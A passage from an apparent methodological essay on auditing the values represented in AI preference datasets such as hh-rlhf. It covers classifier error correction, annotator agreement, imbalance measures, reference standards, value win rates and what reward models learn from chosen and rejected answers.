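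*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends estimating error rates on a sample drawn the same way as the data being measured. Yeste and Rosso's results for single languages show why. When they set the thresholds without a language's own documents, the total for that language was off by 18.5% on average, even though all the languages had the same kinds of documents and the same annotation guidelines. The differences between hh-rlhf and WebGPT or Alpaca are probably larger than those between the languages.

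If 1% of WebGPT exchanges concerned justice, the classifier would have to have missed at least 96% of them, which is hard to believe even for a classifier trained on a different kind of conversation. For Alpaca, it would have to have missed at least 83%, which is easier to believe. Justice is therefore very likely rare in WebGPT and probably rare in Alpaca, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

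If an auditor read 300 random exchanges from WebGPT and found none about justice, the true share would almost certainly be below about 1%.

### When people disagree about the labels

Every correction above treats human labels as the truth, so a corrected count can only be as good as those labels. The expert labels in Yeste and Rosso's experiment come from *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026), whose 66 annotators had research experience on values. They agreed with one another far less than the five annotators of the 2024 audit (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.486, compared with 0.85).

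One of their examples shows how such disagreements arise. A text says that focusing on safety tests will put more qualified drivers "behind the wheel to get kids to school safety". One annotator chose concern for others' welfare and another chose the security of society, and both readings are reasonable.

The two alphas are not directly comparable, for several reasons:

- **Number of categories.** The 2024 audit used seven categories, two of which covered about two thirds of the exchanges. The ValuesML annotators chose among 19 values, some with very similar meanings. When the researchers merged these into Schwartz's original ten, alpha rose to 0.546.
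- **What people labelled.** Each exchange in the 2024 audit came as a ready-made unit and received one label. The ValuesML annotators decided for themselves which stretches of text expressed a value. Their alpha covers only stretches that overlapped by at least half, so it leaves out cases where one person saw a value and another saw none.
- **The annotators.** The five people in the 2024 audit were applying their own categories. The 66 experts trained beforehand, but they worked in nine language groups, with alphas from 0.340 for German to 0.680 for Greek.
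- **The texts.** Many exchanges in hh-rlhf are plain requests for information, which are easy to classify. Scharfbillig and colleagues deliberately selected news articles that seemed likely to express values.

The lower figure was also measured before experienced researchers reviewed the labels and settled disagreements, so the final labels are probably more consistent. But the review did not remove differences between the teams. In the final data, 30% of the English and French sentences are labeled with at least one value, compared with 86% of the Hebrew ones. Some of this difference may be real, but much of it probably reflects how readily each team saw a value. Yeste and Rosso acknowledge that correcting a classifier with each team's labels also reproduces that team's habits.

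Human errors bias shares in the same way as a classifier's. Suppose the annotators in the 2024 audit recognised 90% of the exchanges that concerned justice but also put 1% of all other exchanges in that category. Their 3.12% would then correspond to a true share of (3.12 − 1) / 0.89, or about 2.4%. This is outside the margin of error given above, which covers only sampling error. The overall alpha of 0.85 does not rule out an error of this size, because so few of the exchanges used to calculate it concerned justice.

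### A procedure for auditors

An auditor who wants shares that others can rely on could proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random sample from each dataset or group to be compared, and publish exactly how. To compare chosen and rejected answers, sample both.
2. Have at least two people label the sample independently, and measure their agreement before they discuss it. Report agreement separately for each category, with extra examples of the rare ones if necessary.
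3. Calculate each category's share from the human labels, with a margin of error. If that is precise enough, stop here, since a classifier would add little.
4. Otherwise, run a classifier or language model on the full dataset. Use thresholds that reproduce the human shares in a labelled sample, or average calibrated probabilities. Don't use thresholds tuned for F1.
5. Compare the machine's labels with people's labels in each group, and add the average difference to that group's share. Use labelled items that played no part in training the classifier.
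6. Repeat the calculation on many random resamples of whole conversations, including the choice of thresholds and the corrections, to see how much the results vary.
7. Publish the raw counts, the corrected shares and their margins of error. Where two groups differ by less than the uncertainty in the comparison, report that the audit could not tell them apart.

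## Measuring imbalance, and the standard it is measured against

Obi and colleagues call justice "severely underrepresented" in all three datasets, but they don't give a measure of imbalance or say what share would have been enough. Several standard measures are easy to calculate from the 6,501 exchanges they labelled by hand, but it is harder to choose what to compare the shares with.

### Measures of imbalance

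| Category | Exchanges | Share (p) | Share relative to an even split | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Seeking | 2,403 | 0.370 | 2.59 | 0.368 |
| Wisdom/Knowledge | 1,999 | 0.307 | 2.15 | 0.363 |
| Duty/Accountability | 619 | 0.095 | 0.67 | 0.224 |
| Civility/Tolerance | 495 | 0.076 | 0.53 | 0.196 |
| Empathy/Helpfulness | 396 | 0.061 | 0.43 | 0.170 |
| Well-being/Peace | 386 | 0.059 | 0.42 | 0.168 |
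| Justice/Rights | 203 | 0.031 | 0.22 | 0.108 |

The simplest measure divides the largest count by the smallest:

2,403 / 203 = 11.8

This ratio is easy to explain, but it ignores five of the seven categories and depends heavily on the rarest one, which is usually the hardest to count. Given sampling error in the justice count alone, the ratio could be anywhere from about 10 to 14. Using the classifier's labels for the chosen answers instead of the hand labels raises it to 19. For WebGPT the ratio is nearly 2,000, but that figure depends on about eight exchanges.

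Shannon entropy uses every category. It measures how uncertain someone would be about the category of an exchange picked at random:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H would be 0 if every exchange belonged to the same category, and would reach its maximum, ln 7 = 1.946, if all seven categories were equally common. The last column of the table adds up to 1.597 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural).

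Few people have an intuition for nats, so it helps to convert entropy into an effective number of categories:

e^H = e^1.597 = 4.9

The sample is as varied as one with 4.9 equally common categories, out of a possible 7. This effective number is at most about 2.5 for WebGPT and Alpaca, based on the classifier's shares.

Entropy is much more stable than the ratio, but it has two serious weaknesses for a value audit. It ignores which categories are rare, so swapping the counts for Justice/Rights and Information Seeking would leave it unchanged. Rare categories also barely affect it. Deleting all 203 justice exchanges would lower the effective number only from 4.9 to 4.5, even though the dataset would then contain nothing about the value of most concern in the audit.

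The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the shares with a reference distribution, q:

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0 when the two distributions match and grows as they move apart. If the reference is an even split, every reference share qᵢ is 1/7 and the formula reduces to ln 7 − H, which gives 1.946 − 1.597 = 0.349 nats. The proportion of exchanges that would have to change category to match the reference is easier to interpret. Here it is 39%, which is the combined share of the two utility categories minus two sevenths.

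Only the last two of these measures let the auditor choose a reference. The ratio and the entropy both treat an even split as perfect balance.

### How the grouping changes the result

Adding the categories up by family gives 67.7% for utility values, 13.7% for prosocial values, 12.6% for civic values and 5.9% for well-being. These figures count Duty/Accountability as civic and Civility/Tolerance as prosocial, and both choices are debatable.

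| Categories counted as civic | Civic share | Rarest family |
|---|---|---|
| Justice/Rights alone | 3.1% | Civic |
| Justice/Rights and Duty/Accountability | 12.6% | Well-being |
| Justice/Rights, Duty/Accountability and Civility/Tolerance | 20.3% | Well-being |

The civic share varies more than sixfold depending on how the values are grouped, even though the label on each exchange stays the same. An advocate of almost any position could therefore find a grouping that supports it. Under the broadest grouping, for example, only Empathy/Helpfulness still counts as prosocial, at 6.1%, so prosocial values look scarce and civic values fairly common.

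Using four families instead of seven categories, with duty counted as civic, also changes the summary measures. The effective number is 2.6 out of 4, and the divergence from an even split rises from 0.349 to 0.421. Scores from audits that use different categories are therefore not comparable.

Huang and colleagues provide a more extreme example, from the values that Claude expressed in conversations. At the top level of their taxonomy, the shares of all value expressions are:

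- practical values: 31.4%
- epistemic values: 22.2%
- social values: 21.4%
- protective values: 13.9%
- personal values: 11.1%

This is close to even, with an effective number of 4.7 out of 5. The same data are very uneven at the bottom level, which has 3,307 labels. Five labels, including "helpfulness" and "professionalism", account for nearly 24% of all occurrences, while three quarters of the labels each occur less than 0.04% of the time.

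Auditors should publish the count for every category so that readers can regroup the categories themselves. Ideally, they should also decide how to group the categories before they see the counts.

### An even split

Nobody seems to argue that each value should get the same share of a training dataset, and Obi and colleagues ask only for "reasonable diversity". But readers tend to compare a dataset to an even split when they see a bar chart with two tall bars and five short ones.

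An equal share for every category is a poor standard because it depends on how someone drew up the list. Under the seven categories, Justice/Rights would get one seventh of the data, or 14%. If the researchers had made human rights and animal rights separate categories, the same material would get two eighths, or 25%. Utility values would get 29% under the seven categories and 25% under the four families. They would get nothing under Schwartz's circle, which has no category for wanting information.

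An even split would also produce an odd assistant, because only one exchange in seven would be an immediate request for practical information, and about one in seven would concern rights. The even split is a useful fixed reference point for comparing datasets labelled with the same categories, but a large distance from it does not show that anything is wrong.

### What users ask for

User demand is a more natural standard. If two thirds of requests to an assistant are for information or practical help, a dataset with the same proportion fairly represents what the assistant is asked to do.

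Usage studies support a large utility share. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts practical guidance at around 29% of interactions and information seeking at 24%, up from 14%. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that these two uses and writing are still the most common, although messages about images and other media have grown to 7.8%. Outside work, the largest category is "asking" (seeking information or clarification). At work, people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something.

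These figures cover accounts that individuals manage. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026, excludes business accounts and the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI says it therefore probably understates technical use. Claude's users do more programming. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that coding made up 35% of usage in a million conversations that Anthropic (2026) sampled from one week in February. A dataset that matched this usage would be about one third code, which the seven categories were not meant to cover.

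Usage studies classify what people want done, not the values at stake. Questions about fixing a tap and about what to do when a landlord has changed the locks would presumably both count as practical guidance. So these studies can justify a large share for utility values, but they cannot show whether 3% is too little for justice.

Huang and colleagues come closer because they labelled values. Practical and epistemic values, which roughly correspond to utility values, make up 53.6% of the values Claude expressed. But Huang and colleagues had already excluded the 56% of conversations with mainly factual answers. If all of those counted as utility, the share would be about 80% (0.56 + 0.44 × 0.536). The 68% in the hand-labelled sample lies between 53.6% and 80%.

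The divergence formula shows how much the choice of reference matters. The table below divides the data into utility values and everything else.

| Reference | Utility share in the reference | Divergence of the hand-labelled sample (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Even split of the seven categories | 28.6% | 0.33 |
| Values Claude expressed in subjective conversations | 53.6% | 0.04 |
| The same, with factual conversations counted as utility | About 80% | 0.04 |

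By this measure, the sample is about eight times closer to either estimate of use than to an even split. The two studies' categories match only loosely, since one counts "clarity" and "thoroughness" as practical or epistemic values, while in the other they would not determine an exchange's category. Still, the dominance of utility values in hh-rlhf seems to reflect what assistants are for.

The values a model expresses are an awkward standard for judging training data, because they come partly from training data. If a model rarely mentions fairness because its training data rarely covered it, a dataset that matches the model will look balanced even though it has the same gap.

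Those values also vary by model and language. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) labelled about 310,000 conversations with three models in 20 languages, and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth and deference, while Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution and depth. Claude expressed more warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and more rigour in English and Russian. The differences between models were small, with no model's average more than about a quarter of a standard deviation from the overall mean. Even so, an auditor who used expressed values as the reference would have to specify the model and language.

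The values that users state themselves avoid the circularity. The most common in Huang and colleagues' data are authenticity (3.8% of the subjective conversations), efficiency (2.6%) and clarity (2.2%), and none of the top ten is about justice or rights. Authenticity is more practical here than it sounds, since it came up most in conversations about marketing content, fiction and career materials.

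There is also a good argument against following demand at all, which is that mistakes are more costly in some conversations than in others. Suppose 3% of requests concern someone's rights, and a bad answer to one of them does ten times as much harm as a bad answer elsewhere. If the assistant is equally likely to get either kind wrong, that 3% causes nearly a quarter of the total harm:

(10 × 0.03) / (10 × 0.03 + 1 × 0.97) = 24%

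The factor of ten is invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real figure. But almost any plausible figure would justify giving rare, serious requests more than their natural share.

### What people say they want

Developers could instead ask people. The PRISM survey invited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries to write, in a few sentences, how an AI model should always behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) coded the answers in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, using an adapted list of values based partly on Schwartz's theory.

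| Value requested | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% |
| Helpfulness, friendship and love | 23% |
| Utility | 22% |
| Politeness | 22% |
| Safety (keeping people from danger) | 21% |
| Being easy to understand | 19% |
| Prudence (for example, admitting uncertainty) | 18% |
| Equality and social justice | 12% |
| Privacy | 2% |

The 12% for equality and social justice is a share of respondents, who could each request many values, whereas the 3% for Justice/Rights is a share of hand-labelled exchanges, which each have one label. Comparing the two directly would make it seem that the dataset has only a quarter of the fairness people want. The published counts come to about 4,160 requests for a value, of which 173, or 4.2%, are for equality and social justice. That share is close to the 3% in the exchanges.

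Even this comparison is shaky. People who ask for a fair assistant want it to be fair in everything it does, including writing recipes and job references, so we can infer little from their request about how many conversations should be about fairness. Stated wishes are a better standard for how an assistant answers than for which subjects a dataset covers.

The answers are also less settled than they look in a table. They averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat the results as a record of what was on people's minds. When two human coders labeled a tenth of the answers, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.49. People who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it, such as expert consensus, all sides of an argument, or facts that others might find offensive. Respondents also disagreed about some values. Of the 15% who mentioned whether an AI should seem human,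 57% wanted it to and 33% did not, so a single target share for such a value would satisfy neither group.

What people want in general also differs from what they notice when comparing two answers, as the full keyword search results in *Beyond Preferences* show.

| Theme | HelpSteer 2 reasons | PRISM answers |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Factual accuracy | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |
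| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Ethics | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |

The keyword search's figure for fairness in PRISM is close to the 12% that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found by reading the answers, so the search seems to have worked reasonably well for that theme.

The researchers suggest that values a model already follows rarely come up when people judge its answers. If an annotator compares two replies about shortlisting job applicants and both treat the applicants equally, the annotator will choose between them for some other reason, such as length. A low figure for fairness could therefore mean either that the dataset gives fairness too little coverage or that the model that wrote the answers had already learned to be fair. The count alone cannot show which explanation is right, but testing that model for unfair answers could.

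They also found some evidence that people stand by their general wishes. They produced two short lists of principles for AI, one inferred only from choices in HelpSteer 2, and the other from annotators' written reasons and the general wishes in the PRISM answers. Of 51 participants, 40 preferred the second list for governing AI in the United States, and many of them cited safety, ethics or fairness. But the written reasons may explain some of that preference, and when 50 other people rated the principles one at a time, the two lists scored about the same.

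### What a developer's document asks for

Some developers publish a document that describes how their models should behave, and an auditor could check a dataset against it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) calls for a model that is very helpful but also honest, thoughtful and concerned for the world. Such documents name values without specifying what share of the data each should have, so they cannot provide a full reference distribution. An auditor can still use them to check whether each named value has any usable data.

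*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* includes a check of this kind, made while preparing training experiments. The researchers started from 211 statements that another team had extracted from the constitution. They used a language model to select the 106 that described a clear behaviour, could be judged from one reply, and had an opposite that a model would write. They then removed seven by hand and merged those that overlapped, which left 66 values.

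Next, they searched six public preference datasets, including hh-rlhf and HelpSteer 2, for pairs in which one answer followed a value clearly better than the other. They collected 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values and dropped the other 17 because they found too few. So about a quarter of the easily tested values that one developer asks for have fewer than 4,000 such pairs in some of the best-known public data.

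The figure depends on several choices:

- **The threshold.** The researchers needed 4,000 pairs for their training runs. Nobody has shown that a value needs that many, and a lower number would presumably have kept more values.
- **No shared pairs.** Each pair could serve only one value. If one answer was both kinder and more honest than the other, the pair could count towards kindness or honesty but not both, so some values may have fallen short only because they competed for the same pairs.
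- **The filter.** It removed values that need a long conversation to judge, and those whose opposite a model would refuse to write, such as values about extreme risks to humanity. The check therefore leaves out some of the things a developer cares about most.

This approach is useful because it counts examples and ignores shares. For rare values, the number of examples is generally more informative than the percentage. Four thousand pairs are 0.4% of a dataset of a million, which would look negligible on a bar chart but may be plenty for training, while 3% of a dataset of 1,000 is only 30 examples.

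A gap in public data may not exist in a developer's own data. The same researchers had a language model write 5,000 prompts for each of the 66 values, including the 17 they had dropped.

### Thresholds for a particular use

Obi and colleagues propose a standard that varies with the model's purpose. They argue that a medical model should be able to reason about medical ethics as well as provide medical information, and that a model for children should meet certain value thresholds before release, though they don't suggest any numbers.

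As they describe it, this is mainly a requirement for the finished model, and the direct way to check it is to test the model. A count of training examples gives at best an early warning, but it is still useful because a developer can fix a gap in the data more easily before training than after.

A practical threshold could start from a list of situations. The designers of a hospital's assistant might include a teenager who asks for contraception without telling her parents, a son who wants his father's test results, and a patient who refuses a transfusion. They could then require, say, 50 varied examples of each. If one of these situations makes up 0.1% of real messages, a random sample would have to contain about 50,000 messages to supply them:

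50 / 0.001 = 50,000

Asking doctors and ethicists to write the examples, or searching for them deliberately, would be far cheaper. The resulting dataset would no longer match demand, but that is fine if its purpose is to cover cases the assistant must not get wrong.

Combining these standards seems most sensible for a general assistant. Developers can base the rough proportions for common requests on usage, and set a minimum number of examples for values that come up too rarely to reflect their importance.

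### Variety within a category

A minimum number of examples is of little use if the examples are all alike, so Obi and colleagues worry about variety as well as quantity. A thousand versions of the question about buying a slave would raise the count for Justice/Rights without teaching a model anything about unpaid wages or a disabled child's access to school.

An auditor can measure variety fairly simply by sorting the exchanges in a category into kinds of situation and calculating the effective number of kinds. For example, if the 203 justice exchanges fall into ten kinds, with 140 in one kind and seven in each of the other nine, the effective number is only 3.7.

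The same sorting gives an estimate of how much is missing. The share of exchanges that are the only one of their kind approximates the chance that the next exchange from the same source would be of a new kind. If 30 of the 203 were unique, that chance would be about 15%, and the sample would clearly not cover all the situations that come up. If only two were unique, more data from the same source would add little variety, and the developer would need to look elsewhere for new kinds of exchange.

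For categories too large to sort by hand, an auditor can use embeddings to score the similarity of every pair of exchanges, including each exchange with itself, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With n exchanges and a similarity of sᵢⱼ between exchanges i and j,

effective number of distinct exchanges = n² / Σᵢⱼ sᵢⱼ

The result ranges from 1, if all n exchanges are identical, to n, if each exchange is similar only to itself. The method is fast, but embeddings reflect wording and subject matter, so one dilemma rewritten in several styles may look more varied than it is. A person should read some of the exchanges that the method rates as different.

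Larger categories will usually contain more kinds of situation because they contain more exchanges. To compare categories fairly, the auditor should draw samples of equal size, such as 200 exchanges from each of the seven.

The auditor should also measure the variety of the answers separately from the variety of the requests, because several hundred different questions about people's rights may nearly all get the same advice to consult a lawyer.

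## What a chosen and a rejected answer teach about values

The chosen and rejected halves of hh-rlhf show almost the same mix of values in the 2024 audit. Justice/Rights makes up 1.76% of each, and the gap for Wisdom/Knowledge is about 220 conversations out of 169,352. This seems odd because the dataset is meant to teach models which answers people prefer, and one might expect preferred answers to express different values from rejected ones.

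The main reason is that the labels Obi and colleagues assigned usually follow from the user's request. The two versions of a conversation share that request and differ only in the last answer, which the classifier may not have reached.

A pair can therefore carry a lot of information about a value even when both answers have the same label. For example, a user might ask why hitting a dog is wrong. One answer might be that the law forbids it and the dog suffers, and the other that a dog is property like any other. Both would be labeled Justice/Rights, but the choice between them is entirely about animal rights.

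Equal totals can also hide differences that cancel out. If the chosen answer were labelled Justice and the rejected one Duty in 5,000 pairs, and the labels were reversed in another 5,000, the totals for chosen and rejected answers would still match. Cross-tabulating the two labels for each pair would reveal this. The equal shares suggest that the chosen and rejected answers cover the same topics, but don't show which values people favoured.

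### Coverage and signal

A reward model usually converts the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, r₁ and r₂, into a probability that people prefer the chosen one:

P = σ(r₁ − r₂)

As before, σ maps any number to the range between 0 and 1. Now suppose, as a simplification, that each score is a sum:

r = a + Σᵥ wᵥxᵥ

Here a depends only on the prompt, xᵥ is 1 if the answer expresses value v and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵥ is the weight that the reward model gives to that value. Subtracting one score from the other removes a, along with every value that both answers express. When training increases the probability of the observed choice, it changes each weight in proportion to

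(1 − P) × (xᵥ in the chosen answer − xᵥ in the rejected answer)

The weight goes up if only the chosen answer expresses the value, goes down if only the rejected answer does, and otherwise doesn't change. Real reward models also learn from the difference between the two answers' scores, though they don't store a separate weight for each value.

Coverage and signal are therefore separate quantities. Ten thousand pairs about bereavement in which both answers are equally sympathetic would cover empathy very well but provide almost no signal about it. Three hundred pairs in which only one answer is sympathetic, and people nearly always choose it, would provide a much stronger signal.

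A simple measure of signal is a value's win rate, which is how often people chose the answer that expresses the value when the other answer does not. In the simplified model with only one value, the best-fitting weight is ln(win rate / (1 − win rate)), which is zero when the win rate is 50%.

### How often each value wins

Arora and colleagues published the counts needed to calculate win rates for fifteen values in their four pooled datasets. The last column gives the 95% margin of error, which covers only sampling error.

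| Value | Only the chosen answer expresses it | Only the rejected answer expresses it | Win rate | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legality | 4,439 | 4,104 | 52.0% | 1.1 |
| Justice | 1,859 | 1,731 | 51.8% | 1.6 |
| Open-mindedness | 2,977 | 2,849 | 51.1% | 1.3 |
| Fairness | 6,286 | 6,132 | 50.6% | 0.9 |
| Creativity | 15,570 | 15,209 | 50.6% | 0.6 |
| Personalization | 5,867 | 5,731 | 50.6% | 0.9 |
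| Engagement | 4,429 | 4,470 | 49.8% | 1.0 |
| Privacy | 3,173 | 3,252 | 49.4% | 1.2 |
| Empathy | 31,157 | 35,352 | 46.8% | 0.4 |
| Curiosity | 7,306 | 8,452 | 46.4% | 0.8 |
| Humor | 2,410 | 2,801 | 46.2% | 1.4 |
| Honesty | 14,286 | 17,197 | 45.4% | 0.6 |
| Discretion | 1,184 | 1,444 | 45.1% | 1.9 |
| Deception | 685 | 1,095 | 38.5% | 2.3 |
| Violence | 230 | 407 | 36.1% | 3.7 |

Empathy has by far the most pairs, yet answers that express it are rejected slightly more often than they are chosen. Violence has the fewest pairs and the clearest result. In the simplified model, the best-fitting weights would be about −0.57 for violence, −0.13 for empathy and +0.07 for justice.

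Justice wins only 128 more pairs than it loses. The margin of error on its win rate barely excludes 50%, and with fifteen values in the table, chance could easily produce one result like that. So when two answers do differ on justice, the difference seems to have little effect on which one wins.

Some of the honesty labels in the table probably reflect stock disclaimers, and an answer that opens with what the assistant cannot do is often less useful, so the table does not show that people dislike honesty. Movva and colleagues found that answers in HH-RLHF that deflect or express uncertainty are chosen less often. Curiosity probably has a similar problem because it often appears as a follow-up question, and the same study found that annotators preferred direct advice to clarifying questions.

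Labelling errors also pull win rates towards 50%. If the 62% of empathy labels that human annotators did not confirm were pure noise, with each answer equally likely to win, the win rate for real empathy would be about 42%:

(0.468 − 0.62 × 0.5) / 0.38 = 0.42

Pure noise is an extreme assumption, because many of those answers were probably mildly sympathetic.

Pooling the datasets adds another difficulty, because people judged some of them and GPT-4 judged another. If legality won 60% of the time in a safety dataset and 44% in an equally large dataset about helpfulness, the pooled figure would be 52%, which describes neither dataset. A rate near 50% can also reflect strong disagreement rather than indifference. In Meta's Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers an answer's win rate by 48 points, but they estimate that 18% of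 annotators prefer paragraphs. Values could divide people in the same way.

Before training a model on a value, Arora and colleagues reversed every pair in which the rejected answer expressed it, so that the chosen answer always expressed the value. They therefore did not need win rates, and their trained models cannot show what a model would have learned from the original choices.

### What a reward model picks up

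Comparing answers on many features at once removes some of these confounds. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) did this for hh-rlhf, and looked at a reward model's scores as well as people's choices. It used two reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Both were trained on three other datasets, and one was also trained on hh-rlhf, so comparing them suggests what hh-rlhf added.

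GPT-4 Turbo labelled every conversation for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were "target features", the values that the dataset was meant to teach. The other 17 were "spoiler features", such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a model might learn by accident. The researchers then fitted a regression:

score = αᵢ + Σ βₜ × (1 if the text has feature t, otherwise 0) + error

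Each pair i has its own constant, αᵢ, which accounts for everything the two versions share. The coefficient βₜ, called the "feature imprint", is how many points the score rises when an answer has the feature and the other features stay the same.

The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the model that had not trained on hh-rlhf and 2.09 in the model that had, where the scale ran from −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence was 1.40 in the first model and 0.81 in the second. Training on the dataset evidently taught the model to reward harmless answers, and it still rewarded eloquent ones, though less.

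Revel and colleagues also counted the pairs in which the reward model gave the rejected answer the higher score, which they call alignment resistance. The model agreed with people on 57% of pairs when trained without hh-rlhf and on 74% when trained with it. It still disagreed on 26% of the pairs even after training on them.

| Without hh-rlhf | With hh-rlhf | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo sided with people |
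|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with people | Agreed | 48% | 86% |
| Disagreed | Agreed | 26% | 74% |
| Disagreed | Disagreed | 18% | 34% |
| Agreed | Disagreed | 8% | 47% |

The last column covers only pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured one answer. Where the reward model consistently disagreed with people's choices, GPT-4 Turbo's labels usually did too. People may have chosen carelessly in some of those pairs, or the two models may misjudge what is helpful and harmless in the same way. The numbers are consistent with either explanation.

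The most important figure for a value audit may be that GPT-4 Turbo gave both answers the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of pairs. When the researchers read pairs themselves, they often could not tell the answers apart either. These pairs may still be useful, because yes-or-no labels miss differences of degree. But if most pairs differ little even on the two values the dataset was built to teach, the signal for justice must come from very few pairs.

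To test robustness, the researchers had another model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different style with the same meaning. They kept only the pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels had not changed. The reward model's agreement with people fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in sentiment had a statistically significant effect, and it was small. When the chosen answer became less positive, or the rejected one more positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose by 12% or 13%.

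The regression controls only for the features it includes, and Revel and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way to choose the spoilers. They also found that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them.

### Finding preferences without a list

Movva and colleagues avoid this problem by deriving the features from the differences between answers. They separate "measurable preferences", the ways the two answers in a pair differ, from "expressed preferences", the differences that predict which answer people chose. Measurable preferences are close to coverage, except that they include only what varies within pairs. A win rate is meant to measure expressed preferences.

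To estimate expressed preferences, they use each feature in turn to predict which answer is chosen, holding the difference in length between the answers constant. The result is how much an answer's predicted win rate changes when it has the feature.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Share of pairs | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | 24% | +7 |
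| HH-RLHF | Deflects or expresses uncertainty | 23% | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | 9% | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone without partisan language | 10% | +9 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | 20% | −14 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | 16% | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Takes an optimistic view without criticism | 10% | +12 |
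| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | 13% | −34 |

The sustainability result shows the risk of reading such numbers as people's values. About three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with the question. Someone who wants a cheap hotel may reject an answer about eco-lodges without having anything against the environment. A reward model could still learn to mark down sustainability everywhere, even when it matters to the question. The same could happen with justice if it comes up mainly in unrequested lectures.

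Preference datasets also conflict with one another. HH-RLHF's annotators preferred answers that deflected unethical requests, whereas Chatbot Arena's voters disliked refusals more than almost anything else and often chose the unsafe answer instead. Developers often mix preference datasets, and strong but opposing signals about a value could then largely cancel out.

The researchers tested whether the refusal signal affects training. A reward model they trained on the Arena data scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. When they reversed people's choices in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained again, the score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on the test's other subjects. This is strong evidence that a limited number of pairs can determine what a reward model learns about one value.

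The method can miss rare values because it finds only 32 features per dataset. A value that separates the answers in 1% of pairs, for example, will probably not get its own feature. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features predict people's choices with an average score of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a full reward model. The features therefore miss roughly a third of the predictable signal, and some of what they miss may concern values.

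### When principles conflict

A win rate shows whether a value tends to win, but not which values it wins against. Empathy might lose mostly to accuracy or mostly to brevity, which would mean different things. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) compares values directly. It used GPT-4o to judge which answer in each pair better followed each of 21 principles, such as "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech", or whether there was no difference.

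Every pair then falls into one of three groups: the principles agree (at least one favours an answer and none favours the other), they conflict, or none favours either answer. In the harmlessness part of hh-rlhf and in PKU-SafeRLHF, only 15% to 20% of pairs involved a conflict. Anything a model learns about trading off these principles must come mainly from those pairs.

Buyl and colleagues calculate how often people chose the answer favoured by one principle over the answer favoured by a conflicting one. They combine these results into a ranking, much as chess ratings combine the results of games. In hh-rlhf, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty ranked highest, while being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked lowest, though no principle won every time. This order is roughly what one would expect from the part of the dataset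 that deals with harm, and it might be very different in the part about helpfulness.

When the principles agreed, people still chose the other answer in 28.9% of hh-rlhf pairs and 14.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. The principles can count as agreeing when one mildly favours an answer and the other twenty are irrelevant, and people may have had a good reason that was not on the list. GPT-4o may also have misjudged which answer a principle favours. When GPT-4o itself chose between the answers, it went against the agreed principles less than 1% of the time, presumably because it was agreeing with its own earlier judgements.

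The researchers also compared people's rankings with those of models. Two reward models they trained on hh-rlhf ordered 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles differently from people, while unrelated rankings would differ on 50%. They then used these reward models to fine-tune two language models and asked the language models which answers they preferred. Neither had moved closer to the human ranking. One of them, Llama 3, went against the agreed principles about two thirds of the time both before and after training, so it may have been bad at comparing answers. The test also measures how the models judge other answers, which may differ from how they write their own.

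### A value or the style that comes with it

Suppose that in every pair of a dataset the kinder answer is also the more formal one, and people always choose it. In the simplified model above, kindness and formality would then increase and decrease together, so the data would determine only the sum of their weights. A reward model could learn to give weight to kindness, formality or any mixture of the two and fit the data equally well.

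*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model follows a user's preferred value or preferred style when the user's past choices fit both. Each prompt contained 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user between two AI tools. For example, the user might always prefer a tool that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. The model then had to predict whether the user would choose an informal tool that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice.

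Across nine models, predictions followed the value an average of 30% of the time and the style the other 70%. The rate of following the value ranged from 23% to 40% across models. More examples made no difference. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the average only to 33%, and having them reason first lowered it to 25%, perhaps because they often reasoned about the style. The models followed the value most often when it was tradition (51%) or universalism (42%).

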